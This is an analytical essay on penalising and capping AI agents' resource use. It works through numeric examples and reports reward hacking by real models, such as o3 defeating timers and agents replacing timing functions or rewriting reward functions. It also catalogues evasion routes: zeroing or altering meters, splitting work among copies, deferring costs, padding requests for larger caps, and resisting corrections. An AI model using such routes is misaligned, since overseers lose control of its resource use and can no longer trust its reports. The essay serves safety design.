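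Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and each unit of resource cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. The first unit adds 0.9 to the probability of success, the second 0.09, the third 0.009 and the fourth 0.0009. With no penalty, the agent never stops using more. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit, it stops after three units, because the fourth would add less than the penalty. It is then 99.9% sure of success, and complete certainty would be worth only 0.001 more.

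Under this arrangement, the stakes also affect the agent's resource use much less than they did in the running example with the same kind of penalty. The agent would use four units if success were worth 10 instead of 1, and six if it were worth 1,000. Scoring every task from 0 to 1 prevents even that increase.

The result changes when the maximum utility is hard to approach. Suppose three units give only a 50% chance of success, and 400 more would raise it to 95%. The extra units add 0.45 to expected utility and 0.40 to the penalty, so the agent uses all 403. Its utility never exceeds 1, but it uses more than a hundred times as many units as the easier task required.

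Still, bounding the benefit *u* helps the designer set the penalty. The coefficients that Jiang and colleagues derived for limiting overspending depend on how much the agent could gain by ignoring its budget, and that gain may have no maximum if the benefit is unbounded. If *u* runs from 0 to 1, the gain is at most 1. With a budget of 4 units, a coefficient of 1/(4 × 0.01) = 25 then keeps the chance of overspending to at most 1% on every task, as long as the agent can comply. A fine of more than 1 is enough to rule out any plan that is certain to overspend when a plan within budget is available.

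The drawback is that the agent ignores real differences in benefit above the maximum. In the running example, suppose the designer gives credit for benefit only up to 32, which is what 4 units yield at *k* = 1. At *k* = 10, the agent reaches full credit after 0.27 units and stops, producing a benefit of 32 when 4 units would have produced 320. The limit holds, but the agent does less work because the task is more important.

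Beckstead and Thomas call the general version of this drawback timidity. Near the maximum, a timid agent will refuse any improvement, however large, if it very slightly raises the risk of getting nothing. They find this implausible for many goods, such as additional years of happy life, whose value they doubt is bounded. The objection has less force against an agent with one modest job, because its objective doesn't have to represent everything that matters. For example, a car-painting agent can safely ignore a one-in-a-million chance of curing a disease.

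### Satisficing, strict priority and steep penalties

Satisficing, the laxer rule from the cauldron example, is another way to keep effort from depending on the stakes. It accepts any plan whose chance of success is above a threshold. In the example where each unit cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was, a 95% threshold accepts a plan that uses two units, which has a 99% chance of success. Raising the value of success doesn't change which plans pass, because the threshold is a probability. But plans that use 30 or 3,000 units also pass, and the rule gives no guidance when the best available plan has an 80% chance.

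The obvious repair is to pick whichever passing plan uses the least resource, which is two units here. *Soft optimizer*, an Alignment Forum entry on mild optimisation, warns of a related danger with impact penalties. An agent that tries as hard as it can to drive a penalty towards zero will search through strange plans, so it is more likely to find any flaw in how the designer defined the penalty. The entry favours an agent that gets the penalty fairly low and leaves it there.

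Satisficing may not last, either, because a satisficer that can rewrite itself might become a maximiser, which would probably meet the threshold too. The entry presents the quantilizer as an improvement. A quantilizer aims for a random outcome from, say, the best 1%, judged against what would happen if it did nothing, rather than searching for the single best one. This gives it less reason to build a more powerful optimiser. Other researchers want to abandon maximisation altogether, and the forum post *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* explores designs with no utility function.

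A designer could instead give the limit strict priority. The agent would first compare plans by whether they respect the limit, and would use the benefit only to break ties. No stakes factor could then outweigh the limit. However, Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that when outcomes are uncertain, theories with this structure are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

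A rule against exceeding a budget can go wrong in three ways, depending on how it treats risk. If the agent must make the chance of overspending as small as possible, it will reject a useful plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of an overrun and do nothing. If the rule forbids only plans that are certain to overspend, it allows a plan with a 99% chance of an overrun. If the rule sets a threshold of 1%, the result depends on how the agent divides up its work. The agent would accept a hundred independent jobs one at a time if each had a 0.9% chance of an overrun, but it would have to refuse the same jobs as a single plan, because the chance of at least one overrun is about 60%. A hard cap avoids this problem because it stops the agent based on how much it has used, so nobody has to decide in advance which risks count.

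A steeply rising penalty is meant to act somewhat like a hard limit within the objective. Suppose the penalty in the running example is 4/(5 − *c*) for any use below 5 units. At *k* = 1 the agent uses 4 units, as it did with the price of 4. At *k* = 10 it uses about 4.6, at *k* = 100 about 4.9, and at *k* = 1,000 about 4.96. It never uses 5, because the penalty grows without bound as *c* approaches 5.

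This works only if the agent knows exactly how much it will use. A plan with any chance of using 5 units, even one in a trillion, has an infinite expected penalty. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a proposed impact penalty with the same defect. The penalty was a fraction *X*/*Y*, where *Y* could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, so an agent with that penalty would have devoted all its effort to making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller.

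A penalty without a denominator can also cause this. Arbital gives the general condition that the penalty must not grow faster than its probability shrinks. Suppose an agent sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of going over budget, and each further unit of overrun is half as likely as the one before. If the penalty is the square of the overrun, the expected penalty is 0.006. If the penalty doubles with each unit, every size of overrun adds 0.001 to the expected penalty, so the total has no limit. Testing may not reveal the problem, because an agent might consider such remote possibilities only once it is much more capable.

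The same objection applies to Armstrong and Levinstein's unbounded *R*. Bounding *u* stops the agent from chasing tiny chances of enormous benefits, but an unbounded penalty can make it abandon the whole task to avoid a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Beckstead and Thomas describe this as the negative form of recklessness. For a resource limit, the designer can avoid both problems by also bounding the penalty, at a level far above the most that *u* can gain. The agent will still take some small risks of overspending, at a rate the designer can calculate from the two bounds.

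### When the penalty is too large

A finite penalty can also be too large. With a penalty of *p* per unit and a stakes factor of *k*, the agent in the running example uses 6 − *p*/(2*k*) units, and none once *p* reaches 12*k*. A penalty of 40 per unit would limit the agent to 4 units on a task with *k* = 10, but it would also make the agent leave every task with *k* below 3⅓ undone, including the original one.

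Penalizing only the excess avoids this problem as long as the agent can predict its use, because staying within budget incurs no penalty. The problem returns when the agent is uncertain how much it will use. A penalty of 4,000 per excess unit is enough for stakes factors up to 1,000. But on the original task, a 4-unit plan with a 1% chance of running one unit over would have an expected penalty of 40 and a benefit of 32, so doing nothing scores higher.

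Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Ending the episode also removes the agent's ability to pursue anything else, which incurs a penalty of exactly *λ*, the method's penalty coefficient. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − *λ*, so the agent never finishes when *λ* is above 1.

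### Starting high and lowering the coefficient

An idle agent is easy to notice, which suggests a way to find the right coefficient. The designer starts with one so large that the agent does nothing, then lowers it gradually until the agent does something useful. The attainable utility experiments offer some support for this method. In one of their grid worlds, side effects began to appear only at small values of the coefficient *λ*, and the paper says that designers can "seemingly" lower it until the agent is effective. The method works perfectly in the running example, because each reduction of 1 in the coefficient below 12 adds half a unit of use.

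Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe in general to lower the penalty's weight, *μ*, step by step until the agent acts. A designer might lower *μ* a million times while the agent does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful range and make the agent dangerous. They also think there may be no useful range. If seeing the agent act would change how people think about AI, every action might have a large impact, and the agent could only do nothing or cause harm.

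Plans B and C from earlier show both possibilities. If B is worth 6, no penalty per unit makes the agent choose it. As the designer lowers the penalty, the agent goes straight from idling to running C, which exceeds the budget of 4 units, however small the steps. If B is worth 9, the agent chooses it only when the penalty is between 1.5 and 2.25 per unit. A designer who starts at 10 and keeps halving the penalty misses that range, going from 2.5 to 1.25. Lowering it by a quarter each time would be sure to land in the range, because the top is one and a half times the bottom, but few designers would know in advance how wide the range is.

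Naiff and Goel (2023) agree in *Low-impact agency* that the method depends on a smooth transition from ineffective to harmful behaviour. They add that the designer may be unable to tell when the agent has left the safe range, since the agent might foresee long-term effects that people don't. This worry is more serious for impact than for resource use, because an accurate meter would show that the agent had used 6 units instead of 4.

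Even a successful search finds a coefficient that suits only one level of stakes. When B is worth 9, a designer might settle on a coefficient of 2, and the agent would run B. If the task is worth ten times as much, only coefficients from 15 to 22.5 select B, so at 2 the agent runs C. The designer could search again for each kind of task or keep adjusting the coefficient while the agent works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) takes the second approach, with an update rule that resembles the self-adjusting price's and keeps the long-run rate of violations near a chosen target. Under either rule, the first high-stakes task can still go over budget before the coefficient has risen enough.

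## Ways to lower a penalty without using fewer resources

An agent that loses 4 points for every unit it uses can raise its score by using fewer units. It may also gain by keeping some units out of the count, depending on whether its objective refers to the units it uses or the units counted.

Suppose the objective in the running example subtracts 4 for each unit the agent actually uses. Resetting the meter to zero doesn't change how many units the agent has used, so it gains nothing by its own objective and stops at 4 units. Now suppose the objective subtracts 4 for each unit the meter shows. Resetting the meter removes the whole deduction, so the agent uses 6 units, as it would with no penalty. The two agents behave identically until they can change the reading, so the designer can't distinguish them by testing with a tamper-proof meter.

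### Tampering with the price or the reading

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the function that computes an agent's reward, usually a computer program, from tampering with the information that goes into it. Under a resource penalty, an agent could set the penalty rate in the function to zero or falsify the meter reading that the function receives. In one of their hypothetical examples of false information, a self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver finds that it can appear to be at its destination without going there, and it stops driving.

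To keep the agent from removing the penalty, the designer can have it judge future plans by its current reward function. At the current penalty of 4 per unit, a plan to abolish the penalty and then use 6 units scores 36 − 24 = 12, while using 4 units scores 16. But the agent may then resist legitimate changes too. If the designer intends to raise the penalty to 6 per unit, the agent will later use 3 units, which score only 15 at the current penalty, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. In their grid world, the reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds until the agent passes a user who corrects it. An agent that takes the correction into account avoids the user and gathers rocks, while one that plans as if no correction were coming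 passes the user and then gathers diamonds.

The designer can protect the reading by basing the penalty on what the agent believes it has used, with the meter serving only as evidence. An agent that resets the counter knows it did so and still believes it used 6 units. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes observes its true use. Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent has less reason to falsify information it needs for its own decisions. That gives a resource penalty little protection, because an agent can usually do its job without knowing the meter reading.

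These arguments concern idealised agents. When developers train a real one, they can penalise only the resource use they measure, so the penalty rewards low measurements even if actual use is high. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested an extreme case, in which the model measures its own performance. They trained two small language models to complete a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high even when they didn't affect the reward. An agent that reports its own token count could similarly avoid the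 whole penalty by reporting zero.

Developers often measure running time as a resource, and models asked to write fast programs have repeatedly interfered with the timing. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained to write programs for graphics chips. In the initial training, 82 of 250 programs exploited a gap in what the timer covered, for an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports similar behaviour in finished models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 for a fast program, the model wrote one that kept the scorer from measuring real execution time and returned an answer the scorer had already computed. METR's table lists such cheating in 6 of 24 runs on a task called Optimize a Kernel. The model receives no reward for its score in these tests, so METR infers that it learned to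 cheat in training.

Tampering with the reward function itself may be rarer, although the set-ups differ too much to compare the rates directly. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that became steadily easier to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened less than 1% of the time in new environments, but that further training against it did not eliminate it. The review also notes that such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

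### The street lamp with a resource budget

Users of LessWrong, an online forum, discussed applying a resource penalty to a deliberately modest job. The discussion started from the claim that narrow goals don't imply limited influence. For example, the Sun's rising and setting might interfere with a system's goal of keeping the light on a street corner constant. One participant, speaking as an engineer, replied that a sensible designer would ask only for light within a broad, usable range. Another answered that even this would end in human extinction, because the lamp would treat anyone who might switch it off as a threat and everything else as a source of supplies.

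The engineer then proposed that the lamp maximise

*F*(light at the detectors) − *G*(resources used).

*F* is flat at the best part of the band, falls off smoothly on either side, and accumulates for only five years. *G* rises more steeply as use grows, and might jump at some level far above what the job should need. The engineer accepted that the lamp would still resist early removal and look for ways to guard against asteroids. But looking uses resources, so the lamp would stop once it no longer expected to find a countermeasure worth the resources it would take. It might even reject a plan certain to work if it used too much for the light it gained.

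A critic suggested ways the lamp might get around *G*. It might make itself more intelligent, earn money on the stock market and buy generators, so that its thinking no longer counted towards *G*, and then take over the world to protect the generators. Or, if it monitored its resource use internally, it might build a copy of itself without the monitor. The engineer replied that *G* should cover every resource directed towards the goal, not just power from the utility company, so money the lamp earned would count once the lamp spent it. The critic agreed that this sounded plausible if *G* also covered whatever a copy used.

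A system can understand which resources serve its goal without having an objective that refers to that understanding. This casts doubt on the engineer's view that, although "resources directed towards this goal" is hard to define for a machine, a system able to reason causally about such plans would already have solved that problem. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to defeat the timing fitted the user's intention, the model answered "no" 10 times out of 10, although it had just produced the plan. A designer would still have to connect *G* to what the lamp understands, as a penalty based on the agent's beliefs tries to do.

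A steeply rising penalty can also make copying more attractive. If *G* is *c*²/2, the harm curve from the running example, one agent that uses 4 units loses 8. Two copies that use 2 units each lose only 4 in total if the designer applies *G* to each copy separately. Splitting the work this way raises the agent's best total use from 4 units to 4.8 with two copies and 5.33 with four. A constant penalty of 4 per unit gives no such advantage as long as it applies to every copy. Splitting can also get around separate hard caps, since two agents capped at 4 units each can use 8 together.

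### Gaps in the count

The lamp's generator replaces a metered resource with an unmetered one, and its copy moves work to another agent. An agent can also delay a cost until counting has stopped, or alter the meter. All four methods can defeat a hard cap as well as a penalty, though caps have some protection against delayed costs and altered meters.

| Route | Everyday software example | When it also defeats a cap |
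|---|---|---|
| Switching to a resource without a price | A browser stores web pages on disk to save network traffic | When the other resource has no cap |
| Shifting work to other agents or people | A website has visitors' devices do calculations that its server would otherwise do | When the cap leaves out the helpers' use |
| Delaying costs beyond the period counted | A phone postpones a backup until its monthly data allowance resets | When the cap resets, or the job ends before the cost arises |
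| Altering the meter | A program leaves entries out of the usage log that it writes | When the cutoff relies on the altered reading |

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that run on graphics chips, records versions of all these among agents aiming for low running times. Some agents calculated with less numerical precision than the task specified, which saved time but reduced accuracy. Some moved work to background threads that the timer did not cover. Others returned placeholders and deferred the actual calculation to the correctness check, which was not timed. Agents also replaced the timing functions.

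Switching resources isn't always evasion. A designer who penalizes network traffic may be glad to see the browser use the disk instead. The switch defeats the purpose only if disk space also matters to someone and carries no penalty. In the running example, suppose a second resource works equally well and has neither a penalty nor a cap. With a penalty of 4 per unit on the original resource, the agent moves all 6 units to the second one. With a cap of 4 units on the original resource, it has to move only 2. It uses 6 units in total either way, but the penalty shifts much more of that use to the unrestricted resource.

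An agent can get around a limit that covers a single job or billing period by delaying resource use until afterward. A coding agent, for example, can save tokens by writing a slow program that costs someone more every time it runs. Neither a penalty nor a cap on the original job covers that later expense. A robot's battery gives more protection, because postponing work within one charge doesn't increase the energy available.

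A meter that misses part of the agent's use weakens both penalties and caps. If it records three quarters of each unit, a penalty of 4 per unit works like a penalty of 3, and the agent uses 4.5 units. Under a cap of 4 recorded units, the agent actually uses 5.33. Use rises more under the cap here because the benefit of extra units shrinks quickly. If it shrank more slowly, the same fault could raise use more under the penalty.

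Some caps don't depend on a measurement. If the workshop holds only 20 buckets of water, the broomstick can't pour a twenty-first by changing its counter. It would have to find more water elsewhere.

### What it takes to close them

Counting several resources at once, as Ye and Tan's budgets do, makes it harder for an agent to switch from one resource to another. One cap can partly make up for gaps in another. For example, a cap on rounds of work doesn't limit how much the agent does in each round, but a token cap does. A penalty instead needs a weight for each resource, and these weights must also be right relative to one another. If using memory and using processor time do equal harm but memory is penalized half as much, the agent will still prefer memory wherever it can substitute one for the other. Chen and colleagues showed that extra limits also complicate planning.

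Even a long list can omit something. Another forum participant suggested capping an AI at 10 kilograms of matter, 10 megajoules of energy, no human lives, and nothing with a market value above $1,000. The participant conceded that the AI might use up something its designers never anticipated, and compared this to the trouble people already have with corporations. Someone replied that existing optimisation software is safe partly because it can use only the resources people have explicitly let it try. Listing what an agent may use, rather than what it must conserve, closes the gap, but the agent then has to wait for permission to use anything new, however harmless.

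Moving the meter outside the agent's reach makes tampering harder. In Ye and Tan's scheme, an external monitor keeps the count and stops the agent without relying on its cooperation or changing the model, though it may stop the agent one call too late. *SOL-ExecBench* goes further by running each program in a separate process, checking that the timing functions haven't changed, and having a language model inspect the code beforehand. It also prohibits a standard way of running several streams of work at once on the chip, because agents had used it to hide work. This ban also restricts legitimate programs, and the benchmark's choice of memory management can put some programs at a disadvantage. New exploits still appear occasionally, so people review any program that might become a new scoring baseline.

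Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. Developers could also penalise tampering whenever a monitor detects it, but METR warns that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and repairing the scoring, rather than punishing the model. But each repair takes work and covers only a loophole that someone has found.

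Limits on an agent's resource use also need to cover the work it delegates. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its helpers add up to no more than its own, and the same rule applies to helpers that delegate further. This also removes the advantage of splitting a job among copies, provided that every copy gets its budget from the original. Ye and Tan typically reserve 10–15% of the total for coordination and unexpected needs, which leaves the agents less to start the task with, and they return whatever finished agents leave unused to a shared pool.

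In a test with three agents researching 50 topics, the system never broke the rule, but the rule applied only to the budgets it handed out, not to what the agents used. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A 15% reserve on the experiment's total of 100,000 tokens would not cover that excess of 16,000.

Time spent by people who help the agent is harder to include in a penalty. An agent that asks its user to run the tests, or sends a colleague a long file to check, saves its own tokens but uses someone else's time, which a token meter can't record. The designer could have the agent log each request and penalize it for the estimated minutes, but the estimate might be wrong, and a large penalty would discourage the agent from asking for help when it needs it.

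## Why a binding cap gives an agent reason to seek more room

A cap of 4 units restricts what the agent in the running example can do but doesn't change its objective, which still assigns 36 to using 6 units and 32 to using 4. An agent that maximises this objective has a reason to use its 4 units well, but also to **seek slack**, which means trying to get the limit raised, avoided or padded. A cap of 6 units or more is not binding, so it gives the agent no reason to seek slack on this task.

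### Why more room helps with most goals

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, observed that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better results. So an agent that maximises expected utility will treat gaining resources as a subgoal. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected systems to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

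He also described a drive towards efficiency. If the agent in the running example learned to get 50% more out of each unit, its 4 units would do the work of 6 and its benefit would be 36. Removing the cap would raise its benefit by the same amount. A binding cap therefore rewards efficiency and evading the cap equally, and an agent that only maximizes its score will choose whichever is easier.

Turner (2022) made part of the argument precise in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, by proving that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open. "Most" refers to a count. For example, suppose one action leads to a choice among three final outcomes, another to a choice between two others, and all five outcomes have different values. If we assign those values to the outcomes in every possible way, the best outcome is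 among the three in three fifths of the assignments.

An agent whose cap rises from 4 units to 5 can still use only 4, so its best attainable score can't fall, whatever its goal, and it rises if a fifth unit would help. This argument doesn't need Turner's theorems, which cover agents that must give up some options to get others.

It is more doubtful that the agent will act on this reason. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

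Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues as evidence that agents will seek power. First, the theorems apply most directly to avoiding shutdown, and extending them to accumulating resources is only a conjecture. Second, they rely on counting options. By the same reasoning, most reward functions would favour entering "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Either designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, or counting options is a poor way to predict what agents do. Third, an agent maximises its own values, so how it would behave if those values were shuffled is weak evidence of what it will do.

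The Dreamland objection also applies to caps. Raising the cap from 6 units to 1,000 gives the agent in the running example 994 more levels of use, but it would choose none of them. Its motive for seeking more room depends on the shadow price rather than the number of options. Thorstad's point about the bank applies too, since an agent that also values honesty might pass up a gain of 4. But he mainly argues against the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, whereas an agent can defeat a resource limit by taking two more units.

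Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but suspects that the claim may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The ranking is easy with a single resource, since 5 units allow everything 4 do. It is harder when an agent can choose between more tokens and more money, because the better choice depends on the task.

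### Comparing the motives

With a stakes factor of *k*, removing a cap of 4 units raises the agent's benefit from 32*k* to 36*k*, a gain of 4*k*. An agent under a resource penalty can also gain by evading the penalty. When the penalty is 4 per unit, the agent uses 6 − 2/*k* units and scores 36*k* − 24 + 4/*k*. If the penalty depends on the meter reading, zeroing the meter lets the agent use 6 units without any deduction and score 36*k*, a gain of 24 − 4/*k*.

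| Stakes factor *k* | Gain from removing a cap of 4 | Gain from zeroing the meter at a price of 4 | Gain from raising the cap to 5 | Gain from hiding one unit from the meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 22 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 24 | 23.3 | 18 | 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 23.6 | 30 | 4 |

At *k* = 1, the agent gains 20 by zeroing the meter, five times what it gains by removing the cap. Of that 20, 16 is the deduction it avoids on 4 units it would have used anyway, and 4 comes from using two more. As the stakes rise, the gain from removing the cap grows without limit, while the gain from zeroing the meter stays below 24, the full deduction for 6 units. The two gains are equal near *k* = 5.8, where *k*² − 6*k* + 1 = 0. For evading a single unit, the cap gives the stronger motive once *k* exceeds 4/3.

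These figures assume that the agent maximises its score and can always evade the limit, with no downside. They also assume that the penalty depends on the meter reading rather than on actual use.

The crossing also depends on keeping the penalty at 4 per unit as the stakes change. If the designer raised it to 4*k* per unit, so that the agent always used 4 units, zeroing the meter would gain 20*k*, which is five times the gain from removing the cap at any stakes. At high stakes, a fixed penalty per unit gives the agent less reason to cheat than the cap does because it hardly restricts the agent.

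### Breaking a cap at a cost

Evading a cap usually takes time or money, such as the fee for a second account. Suppose breaking the cap reduces the agent's payoff by *F*, in the same units as its benefit. The agent will break a cap of 4 when 4*k* exceeds *F*. If *F* is 10, it behaves as it did under the flat fine of 10, complying until *k* reaches 2.5. A cap that the agent can break by giving up *F* therefore works as a fine of *F* rather than as a hard cap.

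The designer chooses the size of a penalty, but how hard a cap is to evade depends on how well the software works. *Concordat* (2026), which presents software for running language-model agents, describes a flaw that could have made evasion almost effortless. As in Ye and Tan's scheme, a helper's allowance comes out of the agent's budget. But version 0.0.3 of the software accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper −1,000 tokens would have added 1,000 to the agent's allowance. The developers fixed the flaw in the next version, and the paper doesn't report that any agent exploited it.

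The same level of security protects a penalty's meter better than it protects a cap. Suppose tampering with either lowers the agent's payoff by 24. An agent facing a penalty of 4 per unit never gains by zeroing its meter, whatever the stakes, but an agent with a cap gains by breaking it once *k* exceeds 6. The penalty's meter therefore stays accurate, though the agent still uses 5.8 units at *k* = 10.

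A designer can make the penalty for breaking the cap grow with the stakes by giving the agent no credit for the task if it is caught. If a monitor catches the agent with probability *q*, breaking the cap is worth (1 − *q*) × 36*k* on average, and complying is worth 32*k*. Since *k* multiplies both, it doesn't affect the choice, and the agent complies whenever *q* is above one ninth. Tighter caps need better monitoring because complying with them is worth less. With a cap of 1 unit, complying is worth only 11*k*, so the monitor has to catch the agent about 70% of the time.

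### Omohundro's case for using both

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro proposed developing advanced systems in stages, using early systems with provable limits to help build more powerful successors. In a companion post on mathematical proof, he said these early systems should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, and shut down reliably under specified conditions.

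Engineers could in principle impose such limits on any system, whatever its utility function, but Omohundro warned against giving the system a motive to break them. A proof is reliable only if the model it rests on is accurate, and a system with that motive would look for places where the model is wrong. He compared this to a known attack on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share hardware. One virtual machine extracted a secret key from another, apparently separate one using information leaked through the processor's instruction cache.

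He therefore recommended giving systems utility functions that make them "want" to obey their constraints, as well as proving that the constraints hold. He didn't think the utility function was enough by itself, because a system that aims to comply may fail to find actions that comply, and it interprets the constraint through its own model of the world, which may differ from its designers'. A proven external constraint holds relative to the designers' model.

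The running example supports using a price and a cap together, but the price also gives the agent a reason to tamper with the meter. With a price of 4 and a cap of 4, the agent at *k* = 1 stops at 4 units by choice, so removing the cap gains it nothing. At *k* = 10, removing the cap gains it 32.4, compared with 40 if there were no price. If one meter serves both limits, making it read zero gains the agent 4*k* + 16, or 56 at *k* = 10, which is more than evading either limit would gain if it were the only one. With separate meters, making the price's meter read zero gains 16, and the cap still holds the agent to 4 units.

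### Trying to remove the motive

A designer could try to remove the agent's reason to seek a higher cap by deducting from its score exactly what it would gain from one. But the designer would need to know how large that gain is. A deduction of 4 cancels the gain at *k* = 1 but leaves a net gain of 36 at *k* = 10. The deduction might also miss some routes to extra resources, such as a second account. And an agent that is indifferent to the cap would have no reason to protect it, even if another agent tried to remove it.

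Some agents are indifferent in a simpler sense, because they ignore their budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes an agent built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro that made about 14 searches on average, whether its budget was 30 calls or 100. Ignoring the budget keeps an agent like this from planning to get a larger one, but also from planning how to use the one it has.

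*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that agents will need budgets they can reason about, so that they can use more for a valuable goal and cut back when resources are short. But an agent that can work out what one more unit of a resource would add can also work out what raising its cap is worth.

Writing the cap into the task avoids this difficulty, at least in theory. If the objective is to achieve as much as possible with 4 units, and gives no credit for anything achieved with more, the agent gains nothing from raising the cap, however high the stakes. But if the objective specifies 4 units and the owner later lowers the cap to 3, the agent loses 5*k* and has a reason to get around the new limit. If the objective instead refers to whatever limit is in force, the agent will work within a cap of 3, but it would still gain 4*k* by persuading the owner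 to raise the limit from 4 to 6.

Another option is to set the cap so high that it rarely binds. In the running example, a cap of 6 gives the agent no motive to seek more, however high the stakes, because the benefit always peaks at 6 units. Such a cap is still useful against faults like the research agents' eleven-day loop. But it doesn't reduce the harm to other people, which is 18 at 6 units and 8 at 4, so a designer who wants to reduce that harm needs a cap that binds.

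A cap that binds only occasionally can still give the agent a reason to seek more room in advance. Suppose one task in ten is larger, with a benefit of 24*c* − *c*² that peaks at 12 units. Under a cap of 6, the larger task yields 108 instead of 144. An agent that doesn't yet know which kind of task it has would gain 3.6 on average by removing the cap, almost as much as from removing a cap of 4 on the ordinary task. An agent that can save resources for later tasks has a similar reason to want more than it needs now.

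### Asking for more

An agent can also seek a looser cap openly, by influencing the person who sets it. Suppose the designer asks the agent how much its task matters, *k*, and sets the cap at the best amount for everyone, where the benefit and the harm rise at the same rate. That amount is 12*k*/(2*k* + 1) units, or 4 units at *k* = 1 and about 5.7 at *k* = 10. An agent that reports *k* = 10 when *k* is really 1 gets a benefit of 35.9, nearly as much as it would get with no cap. The harm rises from 8 to 16.3, and the net total falls from 24 to 19.6.

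A designer who expects agents to pad their requests might cut every request by a third. An agent that expects the cut can ask for 9 units to get 6, while an honest agent that needs 4 and asks for 4 gets less than 3.

An agent can also lobby for a lower price. Cutting the price from 4 to 2 leads the agent to use 5 units, as does raising the cap from 4 to 5. At *k* = 1, the agent gains 9 from the lower price and only 3 from the higher cap, so it has more reason to argue for the lower price.

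Requests for extensions cause a different problem, because the agent can make them after the work has begun. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the budgets of state-owned firms in socialist economies, which did little to restrain spending because the firms expected the state to cover their losses.

The indivisible plans from earlier show how an agent could reach the same position under a cap of 4 units. Plan B, worth 6, fits within the cap, while plan C, worth 12, needs 2 more units than the cap allows. If the agent starts plan C anyway, it runs out of resources before finishing. Suppose the unfinished work is worth nothing. The owner can then get a result worth 12 by granting 2 more units, and will find that hard to refuse. If the agent expects an extension with probability *r*, starting plan C has an expected value of 12*r*, so the agent prefers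 C to B whenever *r* is above one half.

An owner who granted every such request would in effect have set a cap of 6. Refusing them all would discourage the agent from starting plan C, but each refusal after the agent has started wastes the 4 units already used. A cutoff that nobody can override removes the temptation, but it also rules out justified extensions.

One way to discourage repeated requests is to make each of them raise the cost of later ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) does this for an agent's temporary extra permissions, which draw on a budget that refills over time. When the system grants a permission, it multiplies the cost by

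1 + *λ* × (the sum of 2^(−*age*/*T*) over all earlier requests),

where *λ* sets the strength of the effect and *T* is the time it takes an earlier request to lose half its influence. Refused requests count as well. If *λ* is 0.5 and the agent made earlier requests a moment ago, one half-life ago and two half-lives ago, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the new permission costs nearly 1.9 times the usual amount. Helper agents share the budget and the history of the agent that created them, so an agent can't avoid the higher cost by having a helper ask.

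If a request is within the agent's permitted scope but over its budget, the system refers it to the owner, who then faces the same temptation to rescue unfinished work. Making requests increasingly difficult also affects agents with good reasons to ask, and if asking becomes too difficult, some may try other ways to get what they need.

### Taking risks when the budget is low

A nearly exhausted budget can also change how an agent treats risk. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose gains and losses change their budget, and whose run ends when the budget reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than it has left, and its owner may have to bear any loss beyond that.

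In one example, an AI assistant loses its user if the user's accumulated satisfaction runs out. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 points and a 10% chance of subtracting 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100, for an average of 4.5. But if the user has only 10 points left and this is the final answer, the agent can lose at most 10. The averages are then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the agent gives the detailed one.

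A larger penalty for the bad outcome doesn't help. Even if the detailed answer risked losing 1,000 points instead of 100, the agent would still lose only its remaining 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer must instead add rewards to the outcomes of a safer action. They can guarantee that this works only if the two actions share no possible outcomes.

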